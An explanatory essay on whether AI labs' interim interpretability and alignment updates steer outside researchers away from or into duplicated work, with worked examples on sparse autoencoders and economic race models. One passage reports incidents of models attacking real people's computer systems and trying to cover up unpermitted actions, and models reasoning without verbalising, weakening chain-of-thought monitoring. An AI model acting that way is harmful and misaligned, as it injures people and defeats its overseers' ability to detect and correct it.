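# Work-in-progress updates from AI labs' interpretability and alignment teams, and their effect on duplicated research

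## What interim updates are and the two claims about their effect

An interim update is a public note on research that is unfinished or that its authors do not think worth a full paper. Research teams at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind here), post these notes on their own research blogs and on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. There are two opposite claims about how the notes affect researchers elsewhere: that early disclosure lets them avoid problems a lab is already working on, and that it draws them into a race with the lab, and with one another, on the same problem.

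Most of the notes come from interpretability and alignment teams. An interpretability team studies what goes on inside a model. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units called neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, so the model's builders cannot learn how it works by reading its code. The front page of *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, says of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". An alignment team works on how models behave. Anthropic's *Research* page says its alignment team works to understand the risks of AI models and find ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. The two kinds of work overlap, and the overlap is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over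 the past year from a long-term effort to reverse-engineer models towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Researchers outside the labs do much of the same work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, and independent groups such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI. A lab can easily want to answer the same question as an outsider, meaning a researcher who does not work at that lab and sees only what it publishes or shares privately.

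### Updates, papers and memos

An interim update reports unfinished work to roughly the same readers as a preprint, but it is only about as polished as an internal memo. A memo can be as rough as its writer likes because only colleagues read it. A paper describes finished work, including the controls, the related literature and enough detail to repeat the method, and referees have usually approved it. A preprint is the same document made public before referees have seen it, but still presented as complete.

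Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is a series of short notes from the interpretability team, which opens by asking readers to treat them like a colleague's thoughts or first experiments, shared "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". An update can be very short. The October 2026 issue, which repeats the request word for word, has only one item, three short paragraphs in which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "Jacobian lens", a tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The item links to a longer post, the code and an online demonstration.

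The same opening sorts the contents into emerging strands, on which the team expects to publish more within months, and minor points that will probably never become papers. Outsiders should take a note on an emerging strand as a warning that a well-equipped team is still working on the subject, while a note on a minor point suggests that the team is about to move on and leave the subject open to others.

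### Duplication, priority and races

Duplication is when two teams unintentionally do the same work, so the second result adds less than other work would have. Replication is deliberately repeating a known result to check or extend it. Priority is the credit for publishing a result first, and scooping is publishing a result before another team that was working on the same one. In a research race, two or more teams hurry to be first on the same problem. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, use "race" more broadly, for any teams working independently and simultaneously on nearly identical projects. Most of the losers in their data did not know they had a rival, so many of their races are closer to duplication.

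Duplicated research is sometimes useful. *The importance of being second* (2018), an editorial in the journal *PLOS Biology*, argued that when two groups find the same thing in parallel, everyone can be more confident in it. The editors preferred this "organic" replication to a planned one afterwards, which is often costly, and gave scooped authors six months from the first article's publication to submit their own. *Complementary Research*, the general policy of the journal's publisher, PLOS, offers the same six months for the same reasons.

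That argument depends on the two results being independent. Two teams unaware of each other are unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas a team that started from another's posted method and code may inherit its errors. So an interim update can make a second result less valuable even if the same number of teams work on the problem. The value of a second result also depends on the field. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where the question (what shape is this protein?) has one right answer and later papers mostly confirm the first. Questions in interpretability are more open, and two teams that apply one method to different models will learn partly different things.

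### The two claims as causal chains

For example, an outsider planning a project on misaligned reasoning that a model never writes down might read Lindsey's post of December 3, 2026, which lists monitoring such reasoning as a current focus of Anthropic's team.

According to the first claim, the post steers the outsider away from the problem. The outsider learns that Anthropic is working on it and assumes that Anthropic has a head start, with access to the internals of its own models, more computing power, and perhaps months of unpublished results. Expecting to finish second and seeing little value in that, the outsider picks another problem. As a result, fewer teams duplicate work and the field covers more ground. Labs reason somewhat like this too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) say that Google DeepMind's team chooses problems by its comparative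 advantage, meaning what it is better placed to do than others.

This reasoning fails if the outsider has no other good problem to work on or does not mind coming second. The outsider's choice depends on the loss they expect from being scooped, which scientists seem to overestimate. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, while in the data it was 3 percent. They also thought a scooped paper would get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, but the actual difference was 21 percent. If AI safety researchers are as pessimistic, the first claim is more likely to describe what they do, but some of them will be abandoning projects worth finishing.

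According to the second claim, the same post leads the outsider to work on the problem. Anthropic's choice of the problem shows that people with access to the newest models think it important and tractable. Preliminary results would also show that some method already works, and released code, like that of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, makes it easier to start. Other readers of the post join too, and each hurries because the rest have read it. The result is more duplication and possibly worse research.

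Structural biology offers some support for the last steps. Stein (2021), in a doctoral thesis, found that proteins that looked more promising beforehand attracted more competition, and that scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. In the most competitive cases, they uploaded their findings two months sooner than for lower-priority proteins, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing and being first, so the second claim probably holds best for outsiders who need credit to get a job or a grant. These findings describe what happens once many teams agree that a problem is promising. They don't involve early announcements, so they don't show whether a lab's note could bring about that agreement.

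Both claims can be true, because a doctoral student may leave a problem that a well-funded company enters. Some readers will do neither. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had begun experiments but not finished when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data collection to a finished structure than teams whose rivals beat them at the very end. In that time they tended to add more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's result to solve their own structure. An outsider who is halfway through a project when a lab posts an update might well do the same.

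### What would tell them apart

Counting papers on a topic before and after a lab posts about it doesn't distinguish between the two claims. A lab may take up a topic because it is already becoming popular, in which case the count would rise even if nobody read the post. The count also includes outsiders who join the topic but misses those who leave it, because a dropped project produces no paper.

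Hill and Stein could include unpublished projects because journals require structural biologists to upload each structure to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database hides each entry from competitors, usually for two to six months. This let them find 1,611 cases in which two or more teams had independently deposited the same structure before seeing a rival's. AI safety has no comparable database that records projects before publication.

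A convincing test would need the dates on which projects began, perhaps from fellowship applications or code repository histories, and would compare problems that a lab disclosed early with similar problems that it didn't disclose until the paper came out. If updates steer outsiders away, fewer outside projects should begin on the disclosed problems, and some existing ones should stop soon after the post. If updates draw outsiders in, more projects should begin, mostly in the weeks after the post, and they should finish faster than usual. The test would also need to track what researchers who leave a problem work on next, since duplication does not fall if they all move to the same second-best problem.

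No one appears to have run a test of this kind on AI safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists avoiding redundant work among the benefits of labs sharing evaluation metrics and other safety know-how, but it argues for this benefit without measuring it. The existing evidence is indirect. The updates show how much an outsider could have learned from them. Economic models of research competition give the conditions under which each chain should hold. Experiments and natural experiments in other fields measure what people did after early disclosure, but those people were not AI safety researchers. Case histories from AI safety cover the right people, but only a few of them and without a comparison group. Only researchers' testimony about why they took up or dropped a problem directly shows the expectations that both chains depend on, and memory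 and tact can distort it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Several of the case histories involve one hypothesis about neural networks and a method that grew out of it. Researchers often find that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

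Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features (properties of the input) into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, with some interference between them.

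An example with three concepts in two neurons shows why rarity matters. Concept A has the pattern (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), so their directions are 120 degrees apart. A concept's reading is the sum of each neuron's activity times the matching number in the concept's pattern, with negative totals counted as zero. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). A's reading is then 1, while B and C total −0.5 and count as zero, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their patterns cancel and every reading is 0.

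A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes the activity of the first network, rewrites it as a list of feature strengths that is longer than the list of neurons but mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activity from that list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

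L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x is the activity, x̂ the rebuilt activity and c the list of feature strengths. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths times a number α that the researchers choose. Suppose that an SAE has already found the patterns A, B and C, that α is 0.1, and that the activity is (1, 0). Three possible answers compare as follows.

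| Strengths of A, B, C | Rebuilt activity | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first two answers both rebuild the activity perfectly, so without the penalty they would tie. The penalty favours "A alone", which is the answer a person can read. But at α = 2 the all-zero answer has the lowest loss, and the SAE discards the information. This is an extreme case of a trade-off that *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes, in which a higher α gives sparser features but a poorer reconstruction. Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely.

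Researchers now dispute both the hypothesis and the need for the method. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition, including the cat-and-car neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. SAEs are still in use. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a new variant that averages a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation, so that investigators have fewer features to read.

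## What the labs post and how much it reveals about coming work

All three labs post informal research notes, but on different sites, at different stages of the work and after different amounts of checking.

### The channels

Anthropic published the first issue of its Circuits Updates, *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, on May 24, 2023. It has eight short research notes with separate authors, followed by summaries of comments on the team's papers and of work by other groups. Chris Olah, Josh Batson and Shan Carter edited the issue and ended it with the warning that "mistakes are very possible". In later issues, items often have their own editor. For example, Harish Kamath edited a note that Anthropic posted in May 2026 on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour. Anthropic's index lists 17 issues up to November 2025: two from 2023, eight from 2024 and seven from 2025.

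The warning about mistakes is worth taking literally. In January 2024 Anthropic recommended ghost grads, a method for reviving dead features, the ones in an SAE that almost never become active and so waste computing power. The method roughly doubled the computing power needed for training, but the team thought it worthwhile because more than half of the features in a very large SAE could be dead. By March the team had changed its mind, so an outsider who adopted ghost grads in January would have roughly doubled their computing needs for a method Anthropic soon dropped. In April Anthropic published a training recipe that left less than 1 percent of features dead without ghost grads.

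Anthropic's alignment team says the Circuits Updates inspired its *Alignment Science Blog*, where it promises to post research notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication but might help others working on similar problems. But most of the blog is finished work. It gained 19 entries between January and July 2026, including benchmarks, auditing tools and complete studies, and none of the one-line summaries on its front page covers what the team will do next. The blog was still in use in November 2026, when Shone and Dunlap's post on individual neurons appeared there.

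OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* opened in December 2025. Its first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to "a lab notebook" and says it is for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". OpenAI wanted to publish promising work early to get feedback. But it also promised "rigorous research contributions", which is a higher standard than a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting has to meet, and work held to a higher standard is usually posted later. Anyone at the company who thinks about making AI safe can contribute. The blog publishes opinion as well as research. By late 2026, one of its two featured posts described a more efficient method for testing model safety, and the other was an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

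A member of OpenAI's alignment team gave a more personal reason for the blog in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum. The author had joined the team that January and found more safety research than expected. Much of it had no suitable outlet, because it was too short or informal for the company's main blog and most OpenAI researchers weren't on LessWrong.

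In the comments on the announcement, one reader asked Naomi Bashkansky whether OpenAI could also post such notes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where that reader would be more likely to see them. Another commenter, apparently from Google DeepMind, said that their team mostly posts informal work directly on those two sites. For one paper, the team had written two posts, one on LessWrong for people deeply involved in AI safety and one on its own blog for machine learning researchers with some interest in the subject. This matters for the first claim, because outsiders can only use a note to avoid duplicating work if they read it. A company site suits researchers who would otherwise post nothing, but someone planning a project has to know to look there.

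Google DeepMind's interpretability team collects its posts on LessWrong in a series called *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. These posts can be much longer than Anthropic's notes. On December 1, 2025, Smith and colleagues published one setting out the team's new priorities. It has eight authors, takes about half an hour to read, and also appeared on the Alignment Forum.

Anthropic and OpenAI started these channels to interest or help people working on similar problems, and OpenAI also wanted criticism. They wanted staff too, and Anthropic's alignment team and OpenAI both end their introductions by saying that they are hiring. Neither company gave reducing duplication as a reason, so if the notes do steer outsiders away from a lab's problems, this is mostly a side effect.

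### What five issues contain

The Circuits Updates from May 2023, January 2024, April 2024, September 2025 and June 2026 contain 27 items in total, excluding the digests. The table below sorts them by what they reveal about the state of the work. Early results are those the authors call preliminary or describe as part of continuing work, and finished results are those they describe in neither way. Negative results are about approaches that failed or that the authors expect to fail. "Other" includes hiring plans, an essay, a discussion of method and problems offered to outsiders.

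| Issue | Finished result | Early result | Research plans | Negative result | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| January 2024 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| April 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| September 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 27 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the April 2024 recipe for training SAEs counts as an early result only because its authors expected to improve it further.

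Nine of the 27 items would have let a reader avoid a project by showing that the team was already working on it. Three are about extracting features from larger and larger models, beginning with the May 2023 note on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. Two are about superposition in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. The other four cover a way of deciding how many features to look for, a method for predicting a model's later activity from its earlier activity, a group working on more interpretable model designs, and a list of priorities. The two negative results would have helped a reader avoid an approach that the team had found inadequate, bringing the total to 11 items, or about 40 percent.

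All 11 come from the first three issues. The September 2025 note follows up on a paper from that March. Anthropic's researchers had compared the features that become active for the same text in English and in French, and later noticed that the overlap grows with the length of the text. In the note, Anthropic's Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compare first and last sentences, find more overlap in the last ones, and conclude that the model builds a fuller understanding as it reads. The finding is useful, but it would save work only for an outsider about to make the same check.

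The notes became shorter partly because unfinished work moved to separate pages. Between October 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic published four that its index describes as preliminary notes, on subjects such as comparing the features of two models. In July 2025 it published several more short studies this way, alongside that month's issue. Someone who read only the Circuits Updates would therefore overestimate how secretive the team had become.

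The most recent notes are also less help to outsiders because they report work that is already finished. The June 2026 item and the October 2026 item on the Jacobian lens both came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship for AI safety. The June item, by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, introduced the turn-averaged SAE. Another model, used as a judge, preferred the new features 77 percent of the time as a complete description of a turn, but the features were worse at picking out one turn from ten (74 percent against 95 for ordinary features). Outsiders could easily have duplicated this work, because it used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download, and conversations from a public dataset. They heard of it only when it was finished and Anthropic posted the results with a link to the full paper. The October item is similar. Anthropic posted it as a follow-up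 to a published paper, and the demonstration uses another downloadable Qwen model.

### How much an item gives away

One of the two negative results shows how a few paragraphs can make a project unnecessary. A researcher who wants neurons with one meaning each might try training a model so that few neurons are active at once. In January 2024 Anthropic's Brian Chen and Chris Olah explained how this can go wrong. Suppose one neuron has to signal which of three concepts is present, and exactly one always is. Its activity level x can be 1 for concept A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The model's last layer then computes a score for each concept, x for A, 3x − 3 for B and 5x − 8 for C, and the model picks the concept with the highest score.

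| Activity of the neuron | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | C |

Only one neuron is active, which is as sparse as possible, but it has three meanings. Chen and Olah also found a neuron with more than one meaning in a small model they had trained to have sparse activity. It fired weakly for personal pronouns, where the model predicted words like "was" and "said", and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", where the model predicted "acy". They expected methods that encourage this to make models harder to understand.

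The other negative result was published too late to help some researchers. Early in its work on dictionary learning, the team tried the method on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, with between 16 and 64 neurons in each layer. Many of the features looked sensible, such as one for a particular way of drawing a zero. But the team had hoped to see an "elbow", a point after which adding features does little to reduce the reconstruction error, because this would suggest that it had found the true number of features. It found no elbow, gave up and moved on to language models, which led to its October 2023 paper. It described the failed attempt three months after that paper, so an outsider who tried the same thing in the summer of 2023 had no warning. The team also wrote that understanding these networks "seems valuable", which some readers may have taken as an invitation to study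 them.

The team sometimes invited outsiders to work on problems. The January 2024 issue listed six open problems that Anthropic said it either didn't expect to work on soon or thought would benefit from several groups exploring them in parallel. It didn't say which reason applied to which problem, which matters to an outsider worried about being scooped, because only the first reason suggests that Anthropic would leave a problem alone for a while. One of the six was to build a toy language model with cross-layer superposition, in which concepts share neurons across several layers. Elsewhere in the same issue, Chen and Olah wrote that they expected to discuss cross-layer superposition more in future, and in October 2024 the team published a new kind of SAE that finds features across layers. An outsider who took up that problem would therefore have been doing work closely related to Anthropic's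 own.

Anthropic handled this better in the April 2024 issue. Olah and three colleagues proposed changing how SAEs learn, so that each feature would affect few of the model's outputs as well as being active on few inputs. They gave the formula and said that, at first glance, the features from a one-layer model seemed about as good as the usual ones. Anthropic planned to return to the idea, perhaps not for a few months, and suggested that someone else might study it in the meantime. This is the only one of the 27 items from which an outsider can learn what the problem is, how far the lab has got and roughly how long they have before the lab returns to it, so it comes closest to what the first claim needs.

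The same issue has the clearest example of a note that makes it easier for others to join in. Tom Conerly and colleagues gave nearly everything needed to repeat their SAE training, including the starting values, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They thought their most important change was to the sparsity penalty, which had been α times the sum of the feature strengths. If nothing limits the length of a feature's pattern, an SAE can lower that penalty without becoming sparser. For example, a feature with the pattern (1, 0) needs a strength of 1 to rebuild the activity (1, 0), so the penalty is α. If the SAE stretches the pattern to (10, 0), a strength of 0.1 is enough, and the penalty falls to 0.1α. In 2023 the team prevented this by fixing every pattern's length at 1. The new recipe lets the lengths vary, but its penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its pattern,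 so the penalty in this example stays at α after stretching.

They also published the results to expect. With 131,072 features and a one-layer model, raising α from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20. When the rebuilt activity replaced the real one, the share of predictive performance the model kept fell from 98 to 91 percent. An outsider could start from this recipe instead of spending months rediscovering it. This fits the second claim, because the recipe makes it easier to compete with Anthropic on better SAEs, but it is just as useful to someone applying SAEs to a question that Anthropic isn't studying.

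The digests of other groups' work also helped, because much duplication is presumably between outsiders, and a lab's notes on its own work can't prevent that. In January 2024 Anthropic described two concurrent papers, one by Hendel and colleagues and one by Todd and colleagues, on how a model represents a task that it has picked up from examples in its input. Both groups found that they could copy a piece of the model's activity into a new input and make the model perform the task there. One group looked at the total activity at a given point and the other at what particular attention heads contributed to it, so the second result added something. A digest like this comes too late for the groups it describes, but later groups can learn from it that the question has been popular. The issues of September 2025, June 2026 and October 2026 have no digest.

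### Statements of priorities

Outsiders can learn about many projects at once from a statement of priorities, including some the lab has dropped. In January 2024 Anthropic's Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote that their team had grown and, given its recent results with dictionary learning, would focus on three areas over the coming months. By April its main groups were working on dictionary learning, attention, and circuits (the chains of features through which a model computes something).

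In the April issue, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer models. Its own team had 17 of them, so a reader who knew the team's plans knew what about a third of that branch was working on. The team had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing through 2025. It published its hiring plans to help people considering a career in the field, so a note can also lead an outsider to join the lab instead of avoiding or racing it.

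That issue also announced a working group on designing models that are easier to interpret. Olah and Jermyn explained that some standard parts of language models had taken up a lot of the team's effort, and that changing the design now might save work later. The group would work with the people who train Anthropic's models. An academic could study the same question on small models but would have little chance of changing the design of a frontier model, so Anthropic had an unusually large advantage here.

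The two most recent statements both describe a move away from earlier research approaches. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that over the past year their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now try to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and check their progress with experiments. In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic.

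One of Lindsey's reasons for it is that reading what a model writes may stop being enough to catch problems. Most monitoring relies on a model's answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore sees more need for white-box monitoring, which inspects the activity inside the model.

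Another reason is the number of incidents in which models, including Anthropic's, have attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act, and Lindsey argues these are natural questions for interpretability. The team has worked a lot on these investigations. It also wants to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour and predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

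Outsiders are more likely to duplicate Anthropic's work in some of these areas than in others. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could investigate an incident involving one of its unreleased models, so advance notice of that work prevents little duplication. Outsiders can, however, develop white-box monitoring methods on models that anyone can download. A broad statement helps least in this area, because "monitoring unverbalized misalignment" could cover dozens of projects, and an outsider who avoided all of them would give up far more projects than Anthropic is likely to take on.

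The posts may be more useful as information about reverse-engineering. Two of the best-equipped teams have moved much of their effort away from it, so other researchers face less competition there. That should make it more attractive to someone who fears being scooped by a lab, but less attractive to someone who takes the labs' choices as evidence of what is promising. But both teams were describing a change that had taken place over the previous year, so an outsider who began a reverse-engineering project in the middle of that year didn't know that the competition was shrinking.

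### From note to paper

Anthropic doesn't label which notes belong to emerging strands of work and which are minor points, so readers usually have to guess from the text. The dates in Anthropic's index show how hard guessing would have been. For six subjects, the table counts the calendar months from an early note to a longer publication.

| Subject | Early note | Longer publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
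| SAE features in large models | January 2024 | May 2024 | 4 months |
| Dictionary learning on a language model | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months |
| Superposition across layers | January 2024 | October 2024 | 9 months |
| Predicting later activity from earlier activity | January 2024 | March 2025 | 14 months |
| Superposition in attention heads | May 2023 | April 2025 | 23 months |
| Interference between weights | May 2023 | July 2025 | 26 months |

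The matches are by subject, and some are looser than others. Among the longer publications, the third and the last two are also informal notes. The March 2025 paper, on tracing a model's computation step by step, used a more elaborate version of the early note's method.

The last row concerns a side effect of superposition. When features share neurons, the connections between them, called weights, get mixed up too, and a model can end up with connections that serve no purpose. In May 2023 Anthropic's Chris Olah worked out a formula for when two weights would interfere and called it "preliminary thinking". A longer note on interference weights followed more than two years later. An outsider could have finished several projects on the subject in that time, and it would have been a mistake to avoid it for fear of being scooped.

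In the two quickest cases, the team described a large effort already under way. In May 2023 it was building the infrastructure for a systematic investigation, and in January 2024 it had already trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters. The slower notes reported only toy models, a formula, an odd neuron in a small model and some early experiments. In some of them, the team expected to discuss the subject again or was excited to investigate it further, but it didn't describe an effort on that scale. Six subjects are too few to establish a rule, and all of them are ones on which the team eventually published. Still, an outsider who wants to know whether a lab will publish soon might do better to look for signs of a large effort under way than for expressions of interest.

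A careful reader could also have guessed a good deal about what the quickest paper would contain. In January 2024 Anthropic reported that many features in its large models were multilingual, responding to the same concept in many languages, and that it had deliberately looked for safety-relevant features in a smaller model. In April it reported that it could now train SAEs with millions of features and had worked out how best to divide computing power between more features and longer training. According to Anthropic's index, the paper, published in May, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, and some of those features "appear to be safety-relevant". Anthropic had made the method, the rough scale and its interest in safety public by April, but had not named the model in its notes. These hints are easier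 to see afterwards, and they were scattered among 17 items, most of which did not lead to a paper as quickly.

Other plans didn't lead to a paper. The working group on interpretable model designs had a name, a purpose and an invitation to apply, so outsiders had good reason to expect results. As of November 2025, 19 months later, the index listed no paper on the subject.

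## What economic models of research competition predict

An outside researcher who reads that a lab is working on the same problem has to decide whether to stay with it and, if so, how soon to publish. Economists study both decisions with models of priority races, in which teams compete for a reward that goes mostly or entirely to the first to finish. The models identify conditions under which an update would steer outsiders away or draw them in, but economists developed them with patents, new drugs and academic journals in mind rather than AI labs, so they aren't evidence of what readers of interim updates actually do.

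### Why good problems get crowded

Too many researchers can end up on a valuable problem even if they all know how crowded it is. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this with a model in which a fixed number of researchers choose freely among open problems of known value. Everyone working on a problem is equally likely to solve it first, and each additional person raises the chance of a solution by less than the previous one did. Researchers keep joining the most valuable problem until the expected reward per person is no higher there than elsewhere.

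When another researcher starts working on a problem, the field benefits only to the extent that a solution becomes more likely. The researcher's own expected reward is larger, because it includes the chance of finishing ahead of people who would have solved the problem anyway. In the standard version of the model, this gap grows as a problem gets more crowded, so the most attractive problems get too many researchers and the others too few.

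The paper gives an example with two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. If there is only one period, the expected total value is 1.5 whether they both take the better problem or take one each. If there is a second period, in which both can work on whatever is left, the expected total is 2.55 if they start on different problems and 2.50 if they both start on the better one. But a researcher whose colleague has taken the better problem expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the other one, so they both start on the better problem. If the better problem is left unsolved, it is still available in the second period, but a researcher who initially leaves it to the other gets only half of that benefit.

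The loss in this example is about 2 percent. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that, with many problems and one particular family of values for them, the best division of researchers would produce up to about 20 percent more than the competitive division.

The result depends on the fact that nobody can reserve the right to work on an open problem, although patents and credit for priority reward solving it. A lab's statement of plans binds no one, so it can reduce crowding only by changing what others expect. In this model those expectations are already correct, so a statement of plans would change nothing.

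Publishing a method makes a problem easier, and Hopenhayn and Squintani show that among equally valuable problems, the easier ones attract too many researchers. Those researchers may also be leaving more valuable problems. In the model in *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), one source of waste is that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects. A lab could cause the same kind of waste by publishing a very good method for a minor problem.

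### Plans and methods: a worked example

Outsiders usually don't know exactly what a lab is doing, so a statement of plans can change their expectations. The following invented example, which does not come from any of the papers, shows when that would help.

A lab is working on problem A, and an outsider can choose A or B. Solving A is worth 10 and solving B is worth 6, and the first team to solve a problem gets all the credit. Each team has a 0.5 chance of solving the problem it works on. If both solve A, the outsider is first with probability w, so a low w means the lab has a large head start.

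The outsider is the only one to solve A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both teams solve it with probability 0.25. The outsider's expected credit on A is therefore

10 × (0.25 + 0.25w) = 2.5 + 2.5w

An outsider's expected payoff from B is 0.5 × 6 = 3. An outsider who knows the lab is working on A chooses B only if w is below 0.2. An outsider who doesn't know, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab is on A, expects at least 3.75 from A, the average of 5 without the lab and at least 2.5 with it. This is more than 3, so that outsider always picks A.

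Suppose w is 0.1. If the lab says nothing, both teams work on A, which at least one of them solves with probability 0.75, so the field's expected value is 7.5. If the lab announces its plan, the outsider moves to B and the expected value rises to 5 + 3 = 8. Now suppose the lab also shares a method in its announcement that raises the outsider's chance of solving A to 0.7. The outsider's expected credit on A becomes 10 × (0.35 + 0.35 × 0.1) = 3.85, so it stays on A. The teams are now racing, but the field's expected value is 10 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 8.5, more than if they had split up.

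The table adds two more cases, one with evenly matched teams and one with a method that helps only a little. The expected credit is based on what the outsider believes at the time, and the last column gives the field's expected value when the lab is actually working on A.

| What the outsider learns | w | Outsider's chance of solving A | Expected credit on A | Choice | Value to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
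| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.88 | A | 7.5 |
| The lab's plan | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | B | 8.0 |
| The lab's plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.75 | A | 7.5 |
| The plan and a weak method | 0.1 | 0.58 | 3.19 | A | 7.9 |
| The plan and a strong method | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.85 | A | 8.5 |

So sharing plans deters outsiders when the lab's head start is large, sharing methods attracts them, and a race does not always leave the field worse off. The race is wasteful with the weak method because the outsider gains more from working on A than the field does, the same gap that causes crowding in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. If q is the outsider's chance of solving A, working on A adds 5q to the field's expected value but earns the outsider 5q × (1 + w), and the difference is credit taken from the lab. With w at 0.1, the outsider stays on A if q is above about 0.55, but the field is better off only if q is above 0.6. A method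 therefore starts a harmful race only if it puts q between those two values.

A head start may deter less than the example suggests. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, analyse two firms that choose between a traditional method and an innovative one that may or may not work. If there is any patent protection and one firm is better at exploiting the innovative method, they duplicate more work on it than would maximise their joint profit.

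An announcement helps more when the lab is more likely to succeed. If the lab's chance of solving A were 0.9 instead of 0.5, moving the outsider to B would raise the field's expected value from 9.5 to 12, a gain of 2.5 instead of 0.5. But the lab may also drop the problem without telling anyone. An outsider who had moved to B would then produce an expected value of 3, instead of the 5 expected from A. If outsiders take announcements at face value and the other numbers are as in the original example, announcing plans does more harm than good once the lab silently drops more than one in five of them. The missing paper from Anthropic's working group on interpretable model designs shows that this is a realistic worry. A lab could avoid most of the harm by posting a one-line note when it stops.

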